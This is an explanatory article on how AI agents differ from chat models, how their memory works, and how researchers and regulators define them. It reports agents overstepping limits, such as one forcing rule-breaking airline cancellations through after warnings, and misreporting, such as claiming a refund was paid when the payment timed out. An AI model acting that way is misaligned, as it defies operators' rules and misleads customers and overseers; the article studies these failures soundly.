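# AI agents and chains of specialised agents: definitions, reliability and accountability

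## How does an AI agent differ from a chat model in its inputs, outputs and memory?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions, receives the results, and continues until it has met a goal or something stops it. Language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large neural networks that developers train on text until they can plausibly continue almost any passage. In a chatbot, the continuation is a reply for a person to read, while in an agent it may be a request to search a database, pay a customer or edit a file, which ordinary software carries out. Developers also link agents in chains, giving each one a role and feeding its output to the next. These chains make it harder to estimate how often a task will succeed and to determine who should be accountable when it fails.

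"Agent" has competing definitions, but the clearest contrast is with a chat model, a language model that turns a conversation into a reply and cannot act by itself. The same underlying model can serve as either, and most of the difference is in the software around it.

In an invented example, Dana writes to an online shop that the £39 kettle she received twelve days ago leaks from the base, and she wants her money back. A chat model handles her message first, and then an agent does.

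### A chat model keeps nothing between calls

A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. If $x$ is the input, $y$ the reply and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, then

$$y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x).$$

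The model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a reply depends on the input and on chance. The model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes this with the programming term "stateless".

A chat still seems continuous because the shop's software resends the whole conversation with each new message. When Dana answers the model's request for her order number with "48213", the software sends the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), her complaint about the kettle, the model's question and her answer. If it sent only her answer, the model would receive a number without any context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request, and adds that they can write the earlier replies themselves. If the transcript contains a promise of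 a full refund, the model will continue from that promise even if no model made it.

Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer to store the transcript on their own servers. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI lets developers save a conversation and reopen it in later sessions or on other devices. The developer sends less text, but the model must still process the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input again when a developer chains responses this way.

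The context window is the maximum number of tokens for one call, including the output. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500 pages. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first when a conversation outgrows the window. In a long enough chat, such an interface would drop Dana's complaint before her later small talk.

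With the shop's returns policy in its system prompt, the chat model can correctly tell Dana that a leaking kettle qualifies within thirty days and give her the form. It can also write "I have refunded your £39". Neither reply moves any money, so Dana or someone at the shop still has to act.

### The harness, the tool call and the loop

A developer turns the chat model into an agent by adding a harness, which is ordinary software that builds the model's input, runs operations for it and stores its records. The harness includes in the input a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The shop's tools might be `find_order`, `read_policy` and `issue_refund`.

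The model can now produce a tool call in place of a reply: a structured request such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result, or observation, to the text. Then it calls the model again with the longer text. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

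```
history = [user_message]
repeat at most N times:
    notes  = retrieve(memory, history)
    output = model(system_prompt, history, notes)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call: return output
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    add result to history
    memory = update(memory, output, result)
```

As a formula, with $s$ for the system prompt and tool list, $h_t$ for the recent history at step $t$, $M_t$ for the stored memory, $a_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for the observation:

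$$a_t \sim p_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid s,\ h_t,\ R(M_t, h_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, a_t, o_t).$$

$R$ is any procedure that retrieves notes from memory, and $U$ is any procedure that updates the memory. The notation is adapted from Du (2026). That survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, stresses that $U$ should not only append notes but also summarise them, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete notes. Without $M$ and the tools, the formula describes a chat model.

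Dana's refund takes four model calls. The first produces a request to find order 48213, and the harness returns the item, the price and the delivery date. The second produces a request for the returns policy, and the harness returns a policy with a thirty-day limit. The third produces a request to refund £39, and the payment system returns a confirmation number. The fourth produces only a message telling Dana that the money is on its way, and the loop ends because there is no tool call. The input to that fourth call holds her complaint, the three requests and their three results.

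Each round resends the whole history. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) acknowledges that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. The computation grows more slowly because each new input begins with an exact copy of the last one, so the server can reuse its work on that part.

In Codex, a turn ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message for the user. Anthropic's loop continues while a field called `stop_reason` has the value "tool_use" and ends on any other value, which may mean a finished answer, a refusal or a token limit. Anthropic also caps the number of rounds when tools run on its servers, and its *How the agent loop works* lists cost limits among the developer's controls. These rules check the form of the output or limit the resources used, but they don't check whether Dana has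 her money. An agent that writes "I have refunded your £39" without calling `issue_refund` still meets the stopping condition. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, rightly reads the phrase "to achieve a goal" as implying a stopping condition, but an agent can meet that condition without achieving the goal.

Mixing reasoning with tool calls goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao and colleagues. To the set $A$ of actions open to an agent, they added a set $\mathcal{L}$ of everything the model could write in words, so the agent chooses from $A \cup \mathcal{L}$. A sentence of reasoning, called a "thought", therefore counts as an action, although it changes nothing outside the agent. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which explains the method to engineers in 3D printing, writes the effect of a thought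 $\hat{a}_t$ as $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, meaning that the thought joins the context $c_t$ and so influences the next action. In Dana's case, the thought might be that the delivery date is known but the returns limit is not, and the next action would be a call to `read_policy`.

Du credits ReAct with a gain of 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a text game, but it is uncertain how much of that gain came from the thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the similarity between *ReAct*'s worked examples and the test tasks, not to the content of the thoughts or their interleaving with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results.

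The objection is a good one against prompting by example, which is how agents mostly got their behaviour in 2022, but it is weaker now. Anthropic states that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, judge that training has largely moved reasoning and tool use into the model's weights. So the harness doesn't quite account for the whole difference between an agent and a chat model, even if the same weights can serve in both.

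### Inputs from many hands

In a plain chat, nearly all the text comes from the developer or the user. An agent's input comes from many more sources. Codex, for example, gives the model several things before the user's first message, including a list of tools, a description of file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user's configuration, further instructions from several files, and a note of the current folder. Every tool result then adds more text. Labels rank the messages by weight, with system messages highest, followed by those from the developer, the user and the model itself.

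For Dana's refund, the extra contributors to the model's input are the order database and whoever last edited the policy page. A larger system might also include a courier's delivery note, a photograph of the leak, or a message from another agent that handles warranties. All of this reaches the model as part of one long input. If the policy page is two years out of date, its thirty-day limit looks the same as a current one, and the agent will find the mistake only if it queries another source that has the right figure. A chat model can also receive an outdated policy, but in that case a developer put it in the prompt, whereas an agent may have retrieved it halfway through a run that nobody was watching.

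### Outputs that take effect

Hu and colleagues sort an agent's actions into five groups: writing text, calling tools, planning, changing the environment directly, and sending messages to other agents. A chat model can write and plan, but Anthropic notes that a model can only describe side effects such as sending an email or updating a record, and needs a tool to carry them out. Bolin observes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes on the user's machine, and that its closing message just describes the change.

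When a model only outputs text, a person has to read it and decide whether to act on it, which provides a check on the model. An agent has such a check only if a developer builds one in. Codex, for instance, instructs the model on when to ask before running a command. It also confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. The sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits.

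Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how often an agent's actions go wrong in a setting close to Dana's. They ran an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, as an airline's service agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The agent had the airline's rules in its system prompt, but the booking tools did not check the cancellation rules. In 54 of 100 episodes, the agent made at least one database change that did not match the reference solution. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, did so in 57 of 200 episodes.

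In one variant of the test, the software returned a warning the first time the agent tried to break a rule, but allowed the identical request if the agent repeated it. The agent received 30 warnings and repeated the request after eight of them, and each time the forbidden change went through. In one of these cases, the simulated customer had said that a colleague promised the cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture". A chat model under the same pressure would have written a wrong sentence but would not have cancelled the reservation.

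### Four kinds of memory

In the simplest case, a chat model's memory is the transcript that the software resends. An agent also has this transcript, which Willison regards as short-term memory built into the loop, and it may have stores that last after the run ends. Sumers and colleagues sort an agent's memory using their CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents) scheme, whose terms come from psychology by way of older AI systems. Working memory is for the current task, episodic memory for past experience, semantic memory for facts, and procedural memory for ways of doing things.

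| Memory | In the kettle case | How it gets there | How the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Dana's complaint, the order record, the refund confirmation | The harness adds each output and result during the run | The harness builds each model input from it |
| Episodic | "3 May: refunded order 48213, leaking kettle" | The agent or the harness saves a record of what happened | A search finds past cases by likeness, date or importance |
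| Semantic | "Damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days" | A developer loads documents, or the model draws a rule from past cases | A search or database query finds the fact |
| Procedural | The refund script and the model's weights | Developers write code and train the model; some agents save new scripts | The harness runs the code, and every model call uses the weights |

CoALA also divides an agent's actions into external actions, which affect the world, and internal actions, which affect its memory. The internal actions are retrieval, which copies information from a long-term store into working memory; reasoning, which updates working memory; and learning, which writes to a long-term store. In each cycle, the agent can retrieve and reason while it weighs possible actions, and then it executes one, such as making a payment or saving a note in a long-term store.

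Du treats working memory and the context window as the same thing. Sumers and colleagues define working memory more broadly, as a data structure that the harness keeps between calls and uses to select what to show the model. The broader definition is more useful for tracing mistakes, since the harness may hold a fact that the model never received. Hu and colleagues instead divide memory into factual, experiential and working memory. They argue that "short-term" and "long-term" describe when an agent uses its memory and need not refer to separate parts.

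Retrieval from episodic or semantic memory usually works by similarity. Software converts each record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the current message in the same way and fetches the few records whose lists are closest. This method can search millions of records but, as Du remarks, it cannot find what caused what. A customer who asks "why did that fail?" needs the record of the failure, but the closest match may well be another customer's question about why something failed.

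An agent's memory system also needs a way to decide what to store. Du describes some systems that follow fixed rules, such as writing a summary after a set number of turns, and others that give the model "save" and "search" tools. In a few recent systems, training has shaped the choice. The hardest step is turning records of individual episodes into general facts. In Du's example, an agent that has handled hundreds of returns requests might store the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days can have an express replacement. The rule summarises the agent's past decisions, so it matches company policy only if those decisions were correct. Du calls this kind of generalisation fragile and hard to validate.

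Sumers and colleagues consider procedural memory by far the riskiest kind to write to, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. If the agent saves a wrong note about Dana, it will probably mishandle Dana's case, but a faulty refund script will affect everyone who asks for a refund.

An agent can lose information even within one run. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Early versions used a written summary. The current one includes an encrypted item, so a person who later inspects the run cannot simply read what was kept. Du calls the general problem "summarization drift", in which each round of compression drops rare details. An instruction such as "never call the production database directly" may survive one round and be gone by the third, though Du offers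 this as an illustration, not a measurement. In the shop, the lost detail could be that Dana has already had one refund this month.

### Retrieval can lose track of a task

Agents with added memory do much better on some tests. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, where agents with active memory completed more than 80% and agents with only a long context about 45%. The memory there had to carry results between sessions, whereas the experiment by Zhang and colleagues required an exact account of which steps of a single job were done and which remained.

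Each main episode gave the agent a purchasing plan of ten or fifteen steps, some of which depended on others. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one, mentioned finished ones again as if they were new, and ordered one genuine repeat. The agent carried out a step by writing a line with that step's code and the current work-order number, and a program checked that the line matched exactly. An episode counted as a success only if every step that was due happened once and nothing else happened. Under this strict standard, Qwen3-235B completed only 38% of ten-step episodes with the full transcript, even though it handled 91% of turns correctly. A shop would apply the same standard to refunds, because even one double payment is unacceptable.

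The researchers tested two kinds of retrieval memory. One fetched the five most similar past exchanges word for word. The other, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from the conversation and searches them later. The researchers tested each kind both as a replacement for the full transcript and as an addition to it. When it replaced the transcript, the agent kept only the plan, the last two exchanges and whatever the search returned. Every condition had 128 episodes.

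| What the agent had to go on | Ten steps | Fifteen steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 38% | 50% |
| Five similar exchanges, no transcript | 0 of 128 | 2 of 128 |
| Mem0, no transcript | 0 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Transcript and five similar exchanges | 67% | 71% |
| Transcript and Mem0 | 43% | 45% |
| Transcript and an accurate checklist from the system | 55% | 59% |
| Transcript and a list that the agent kept itself | 70% | 79% |

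Once the store held a record, the similarity search returned something on every turn that used it. The agents still omitted 157 and 203 steps with the five exchanges and 299 and 274 with Mem0, compared with 35 and 24 with the transcript. A similarity search returns records that resemble the current request, but it does not list which steps remain or mark which of the recalled work is finished.

Adding the five exchanges to the transcript helped, but adding Mem0 made no reliable difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wording. The similarity search returned the agent's own earlier receipt line, and the agent never repeated a step when the recalled text included its receipt. Mem0 returned a paraphrase, for instance that a task "has been completed" with a given reference. In the fifteen-step episodes, the agent wrongly repeated a step on 71 turns, and on 57 of them the input contained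 an accurate paraphrase naming that step and its receipt number.

The agent's own list worked better than the accurate checklist, which the researchers take as a sign that writing a status down influences later behaviour more than reading it does. With its own list, the agent still wrongly repeated some steps, nearly always after marking them as done itself. But on another benchmark, PM-Bench, which covers a simulated week of about eighty steps, the system's record worked better than the agent's own because the agent missed updates.

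These figures come from one model working on artificial tasks without a reasoning phase before each turn. With reasoning, the same model completed 80% and 63% of episodes from the transcript alone, and a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed all 32 of its episodes once the plan explicitly stated that each step happens only once. The researchers did not test the retrieval memories with reasoning switched on. A transcript of 44 turns is also short by current standards, so the agent could have kept all of it. The "0 of 128" result is evidence against using similarity search as the only record of what an agent still has to do, but it should not be read as the typical success rate for agents with memory. A better model would not necessarily fix the problem, because it cannot act on an obligation that is missing from its input.

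### A false record outlives the run that made it

The records in those experiments were true, but an agent can also save a false one. Suppose the payment system fails to respond in Dana's case. The tool returns "timeout", and no money has moved, but the model tells her that the refund is complete and saves the note "Order 48213, refund paid." When the run ends, the note remains, but the harness discards the working memory, including the "timeout" result. Unless someone has kept a log, the only evidence against the note is lost.

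A week later Dana writes that nothing has arrived. The agent starts a new run with an empty history, searches the memory store for her order number and finds the note. The model receives it as plain text, with no sign that it began as a mistake, and tells Dana that the shop has already paid her. The agent then saves another note: "Customer asked about refund, confirmed as paid." The store now holds two records that agree, but the second is based entirely on the first. Du describes the general loop, in which an agent's decisions determine what goes into memory and memory shapes later decisions, so one bad write can pollute the store for many steps. In the formula above, the error has passed from $a_t$ into $M_{t+1}$, and every later action that retrieves it depends on it.

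A chat model can tell Dana the same falsehood, but if its only memory is the transcript sent again with each message, the falsehood won't carry over into her next conversation. Storage by the vendor can weaken that protection. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default but sets no such limit on the conversation objects that developers can reopen later.

Zhang and colleagues measured how false entries in an agent's record affect its performance within a single task. In one arrangement, software outside the model kept the record of the purchasing plan and refused any action that contradicted it. With an accurate record, the agent completed 98% of episodes. The researchers then corrupted the record at random by marking steps as done or removing the links between them. Success fell to 72% at an average of 0.8 corruptions per episode, 41% at 1.9, and 6% at 6.5. Falsely marking any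 single step as done made the episode fail, because the software then blocked a step the agent still needed to take.

Their design suggests a partial remedy. A step counted as "done" only when the agent produced a valid receipt, not when it merely said it had finished. A shop could likewise mark a refund as paid only when the payment system returns a confirmation number, in which case the timeout would have left Dana's refund open. Du recommends keeping the raw records alongside any summary, so that someone can check a note against the event behind it. Neither measure removes a false note that is already in memory, and Sumers and colleagues observed in 2023 that researchers had given little attention to changing or deleting what an agent has stored. By the time anyone at the shop learns about the timeout, they may have to correct the first note, the second note that relied on it, and any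 general rule the agent has since drawn from its refund cases. If several agents share a memory, the shop may also have to correct whatever the others have done based on the false note.

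## How do researchers, companies and governments define an AI agent?

Dana's refund agent has a loop, three tools and a store of notes, and published definitions disagree about which of these make it an agent. Under some definitions, a system only has to sense and act. Developers usually use the term for a system in which a model chooses its own next step, while some public bodies use "agentic AI" only for several agents working together. The disagreement matters less in EU law than one might expect, because the AI Act regulates "AI systems" and has no separate category for agents.

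Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter, and a language model sorted them into 13 groups. The difficulty of defining the term is older than language models. In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge repeated a remark by fellow computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers, just as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI.

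### Perceiving and acting

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce an effect. A thermostat qualifies, since it reads the temperature and switches a boiler. A chat model also qualifies if receiving typed text counts as perceiving and displaying a reply counts as acting. Russell and Norvig offered the definition as a way to analyse systems, not to sort them into agents and non-agents. It does little to help a regulator decide which software needs extra rules.

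Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set a higher bar in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* (1995). Their "weak notion" of an agent has four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without people's direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there.
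- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative towards a goal and does more than respond.

Dana's agent fairly clearly has the first three properties. It is only modestly pro-active, because it looks up the returns policy without being told to but does nothing until she writes. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but doesn't communicate or take initiative. Wooldridge and Jennings also described a stronger notion, which adds mental terms such as belief and intention. Neither notion requires a language model, so a program with hand-written rules could meet both.

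### A model that chooses its next step

People who make agents from language models tend to define them by how they are built. Willison's definition is "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. This excludes thermostats, which have no language model, and plain chat models, which have no tools. It doesn't require long-term memory, which Willison would add as more tools. He decided against specifying that a user sets the goal, because in some products another model sets it. The definition therefore includes sub-agents, which receive their tasks from other agents.

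OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, prefers "AI systems that can do work for you independently". This describes what the customer gets but not how the system works, so it would also cover a fixed script that pays refunds overnight. Willison complains that OpenAI uses the word inconsistently. He points out that its "ChatGPT agent" is a product that operates a web browser, while its Agents SDK is a code library much closer to tools in a loop. Unlike Willison's definition, Altman's implies a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, because it includes the words "for you". Anyone asking who should answer for a wrong refund will need to know who the principal is.

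Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents by what determines the order of the steps. In a workflow, models and tools run "through predefined code paths". In an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both types "agentic systems". A refund workflow might always call a model three times, to extract the order number, compare the complaint with the policy, and write the reply. An agent with the same tools could choose not to reread the policy, or stop to ask the customer for a photograph of the defect. A workflow's programmer can list every path in advance, which is one reason Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

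This is the most useful of the developers' distinctions, but Anthropic's own examples don't all fit it neatly. Its list of workflows includes orchestrator-workers, in which a central model "dynamically breaks down tasks", delegates the parts to other models and combines their results. The programmer doesn't define those parts in advance, so the central model fits the definition of an agent at least as well. Presumably Anthropic counts it as a workflow because code fixes the outline (divide, delegate, combine) and the model only fills in the details. Many real systems mix steps fixed by a programmer with steps chosen by a model, so it is often clearer to ask whether the programmer or the model chose a particular step than to classify the whole system.

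### One agent or several

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI", terms that companies often use interchangeably. It published a paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, in February 2026, and its blog post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives both definitions. AI agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy". They work towards specific goals, use tools when these help, and adjust when their inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI generally means "systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents" that divide a task among themselves and pursue complex goals for long periods with little human supervision.

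The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). It defines an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals, whereas agentic AI coordinates several agents, manages their communication and distributes the work. In its example of a medical diagnosis system, one agent analyses scans while another retrieves the patient's records. A third combines their results, requests more tests if needed and suggests diagnoses, and a fourth coordinates the others and handles errors. The EDPS judged in November 2025 that most practical applications, including those for writing code, did not meet this definition of agentic AI.

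The same report also has a looser definition, which a single agent can meet. In the foreword, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, describes agentic AI as systems that make decisions, take actions and achieve goals "without constant human intervention".

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compares eleven official and private frameworks, criticises definitions that depend on the number of agents. It argues that a single model in a loop can do real damage if it has permission to write to a live database, while several models that only exchange messages may have little effect. The criticism is right about risk. Dana's agent can pay the wrong person because it has `issue_refund`, and three models that discuss the returns policy without a payment tool cannot. But the number of agents does affect how hard a failure is to trace, because each handoff of work from one agent to another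 adds a place where the mistake may have entered. "Agentic AI" in the OECD's sense is therefore a reasonable label for systems whose failures are hard to trace, but a poor label for dangerous ones.

A 2025 European Commission report, quoted by Osmond and Jego, calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system". The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help page for companies, says more cautiously that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, and that the relation between the terms "agentic AI" and "AI agent" is still evolving.

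### Inputs and memory are mostly missing

In a paper, the OECD compared definitions from 18 sources with the elements of its own definition of an AI system. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press article from PPC Land, all 18 include objectives and outputs, and autonomy is also common. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment appear frequently, while inference is often only implied. Only four mention data or input.

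Most definitions describe an agent's purpose and actions but leave out what it reads. PPC Land suggests that the field takes data handling for granted, which is plausible, since a system that perceives must have some input and the OECD's wording mentions "changing inputs". Adding "receives input" to a definition would do little to separate agents from chat models, which also receive input. An agent differs in where its input comes from, because it fetches material during the run that neither its developer nor its user may have seen.

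None of the main definitions includes that difference. The European Commission's comes closest, because it requires an agent to process input from its environment and act on the result. The omission matters because a list of an agent's goals and actions will not show that it relied on an outdated policy page. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to start their compliance work with an inventory that covers data flows and connected systems as well as external actions and the people affected.

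The OECD did not count how many definitions mention memory. The closest element it looked for was adaptiveness. Data protection authorities, by contrast, tend to name memory. The EDPS describes agentic AI as having persistent memory that lasts after the system reaches a goal. Spain's authority, the AEPD, includes memory in its list of common characteristics, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. In *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the law firm Freshfields calls persistent memory a defining feature of agentic systems and reports that the AEPD wants companies to separate it between users and limit how long they keep it. These authorities protect personal data, such as Dana's order history, which would stay in an agent's memory after her case closes.

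Memory is still a poor requirement for calling a system an agent. If the shop deleted the agent's long-term memory, the agent could refund Dana's £39 exactly as before, and it would be odd to say that it was no longer an agent. It is better to ask separately what memory an agent has, because that determines how long an error can last.

Osmond and Jego go further and call agents' learning and memory a "myth". They argue that because the model's weights stay fixed, a regulator might demand a new assessment of a system that "has not changed at all". The weights do stay fixed in standard deployments, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the system also includes the store where the agent saves information. After the agent saves "Order 48213, refund paid", it answers the same message from Dana differently than it would have the day before. Fixed weights therefore don't settle whether a change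 to the store should ever trigger a new legal assessment.

### Three tool calls and write access

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, counts a product as an agent only if it has four properties. The index takes these properties from earlier work rather than proposing a new definition. Two of them have thresholds that an outsider can check fairly easily.

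| Property | What it means | Threshold in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes consequential decisions with minimal oversight | Performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | Breaks a high-level objective into smaller goals and plans ahead | Reliably makes at least three autonomous tool calls, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Changes its environment substantially through tools | Has write access to a computer and can choose its tools |
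| Generality | Copes with vague instructions and adapts to related new tasks | No number; a single narrow function is not enough |

Dana's refund takes exactly three tool calls, so her agent just meets the threshold for goal complexity, and its payment tool arguably gives it write access. If it can only issue refunds, however, it fails the generality criterion. Excluding such a narrow agent is sensible for a catalogue of products with broad effects, but a safety rule with the same criteria would miss an agent that makes payments all day.

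The Index also excludes products that the public cannot use or that serve only one domain. It leaves out GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, as a narrow coding tool but includes Claude Code, which can do general work by writing code. *Exploring Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a conference paper, uses Copilot as its example of an agentic system, but this doesn't really conflict with the Index's exclusion, which is based on scope. Thirteen of the 30 products in the Index are business platforms. Staufer and colleagues describe these as typically workflow builders with agentic actions inside individual steps, the same mixture as in Anthropic's orchestrator example.

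Thresholds turn a matter of degree into a yes or no, and the Index takes its degrees from two graded accounts. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade a system separately on autonomy, efficacy (its power to affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The result is a profile, so a chess program can score high on autonomy during a game and very low on generality. Feng and colleagues use a single scale of five levels, based on the role left to the user:

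| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the execution with the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Decides only on risky steps or when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with at most the power to stop the agent |

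The Index requires at least "intermediate" autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and equates it with level 2 on the other scale, but the two match only loosely. An intermediate agent does most tasks independently and refers critical decisions to a person, which sounds closer to level 3 or 4 than to the shared planning and execution of level 2. A regulator who wrote "level 3" into a rule would have to specify which scale the rule used.

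### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Osmond and Jego reject scales of autonomy, such as the EU AI Act's "varying levels of autonomy" and the US standards agency NIST's range of arrangements from "fully autonomous to fully manual". In their view, these scales wrongly place a chat model and a payment agent on one line and distinguish them only by how much a person is involved. An unattended chat model still produces only text until a developer adds the loop and the tools, so removing the person does not make it an agent. They conclude that autonomy is a structural change and not "a 'level' or a slider".

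Agents that run in a loop can still differ in how much autonomy they have. The OECD's paper, as PPC Land summarises it, distinguishes four levels of autonomy for actions, and Dana's £39 refund could happen at any of them. With no action autonomy, the agent recommends the refund and an employee decides whether to pay it. With low autonomy, the agent prepares the payment and the harness waits for an employee to approve it. With medium autonomy, the payment goes through after, say, ten minutes unless someone cancels it. With high autonomy, it goes through at once. The last three levels can use the same model, loop and tools, and differ only in the harness's approval rule.

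One could even put a number on it:

$$u = \frac{\text{tool calls that run without a person's approval}}{\text{all tool calls in the run}}.$$

If an employee approves only the payment, Dana's run has $u = 2/3$, and if nobody approves anything, $u = 1$. The measure is crude because it gives reading a policy the same weight as paying out money. A shop would do better to set a rule for each action. It could let the agent read anything and pay refunds up to £50, but have it ask an employee before paying larger ones. The agent's level of autonomy would then depend on the action.

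Organisations use these intermediate settings. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 organisations, none of which reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They commonly limited the scope of the task and required a person's approval for irreversible actions such as payments or deleting data, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). The 25 were drawn from 74 organisations contacted, and nine were Japanese, so the interviews cannot establish how common each practice is.

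Osmond and Jego partly concede that autonomy is a matter of degree. They define it at one point as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's text and the execution of a call, but a developer can add that step to some calls and omit it from others. Their proposed definition of agentic AI includes "minimal human intervention", which also allows for degrees, and they refer to "Level 3 autonomous agents".

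Even the structural distinction has borderline cases. Someone who asks a chat model for a command, pastes it into a terminal, and pastes the result back into the chat is doing by hand what a harness does. Replacing the pasting with software and an "approve" button creates an agent by most developers' definitions, though the same person still decides on every step.

It seems best to separate two questions. The first is whether software carries out the model's requests in a loop, and with which tools, which is mostly a matter of structure. The second is how many of those requests a person can stop, which is a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego's argument is a good reason not to rely on the second question alone, because a description of human involvement can omit the permissions that determine what the system can do.

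### Six systems under the same definitions

The definitions differ most clearly on simple cases. In the table, the chat model with search can look up web pages but cannot change them. The workflow is the refund procedure, which makes three model calls in a fixed order before ordinary code pays the refund. The coding agent edits files and runs tests until they pass, and the orchestrator hands parts of a job to sub-agents with their own tools.

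| System | Russell and Norvig | Willison | Anthropic | Staufer and colleagues | OECD | AI system under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | No | No | No | Neither term | No, if it only follows a fixed rule |
| Plain chat model | Agent | No | No | No | Neither term | Yes |
| Chat model with search | Agent | Agent, if it can search repeatedly | Agent, if the model directs the search | No, it lacks write access | AI agent, arguably | Yes |
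| Fixed three-stage workflow | Agent | No | Workflow | No, code chooses the tools | Unclear | Yes |
| Coding agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, if it can also do general tasks | AI agent | Yes |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | Agent | Agent | On its list of workflows, but fits its definition of an agent | Agent, if it meets the other thresholds | Agentic AI | Yes |

Some of these answers come directly from the sources. The rest are inferred from the wording, and some of those are uncertain. The OECD discusses the thermostat itself and, according to PPC Land, distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves forming goals independently, long-term reasoning and strategic adaptation. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. By that strict standard, Dana's agent has little agency either, because she and the shop supply its goal.

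The chat model with search is the hardest case to classify. It has the loop, since it reads from outside sources, repeats and stops, but it cannot edit a file or make a payment. Someone mainly concerned about harmful actions can reasonably leave it out, while someone concerned about bad inputs should include it, because misleading text from a web page can enter its answer just as it would enter an agent's. Search also has some outside effects, since a query that contains Dana's address sends that address to another company.

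### Which disagreements change who is regulated

The last column of the table shows that every system with a language model counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies every part of this definition. Its autonomy can range from needing approval for each action to needing none, it adapts by accumulating memory, and it influences its environment by using tools. An agent without memory also qualifies, because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt. A simple thermostat does not qualify, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules people wrote.

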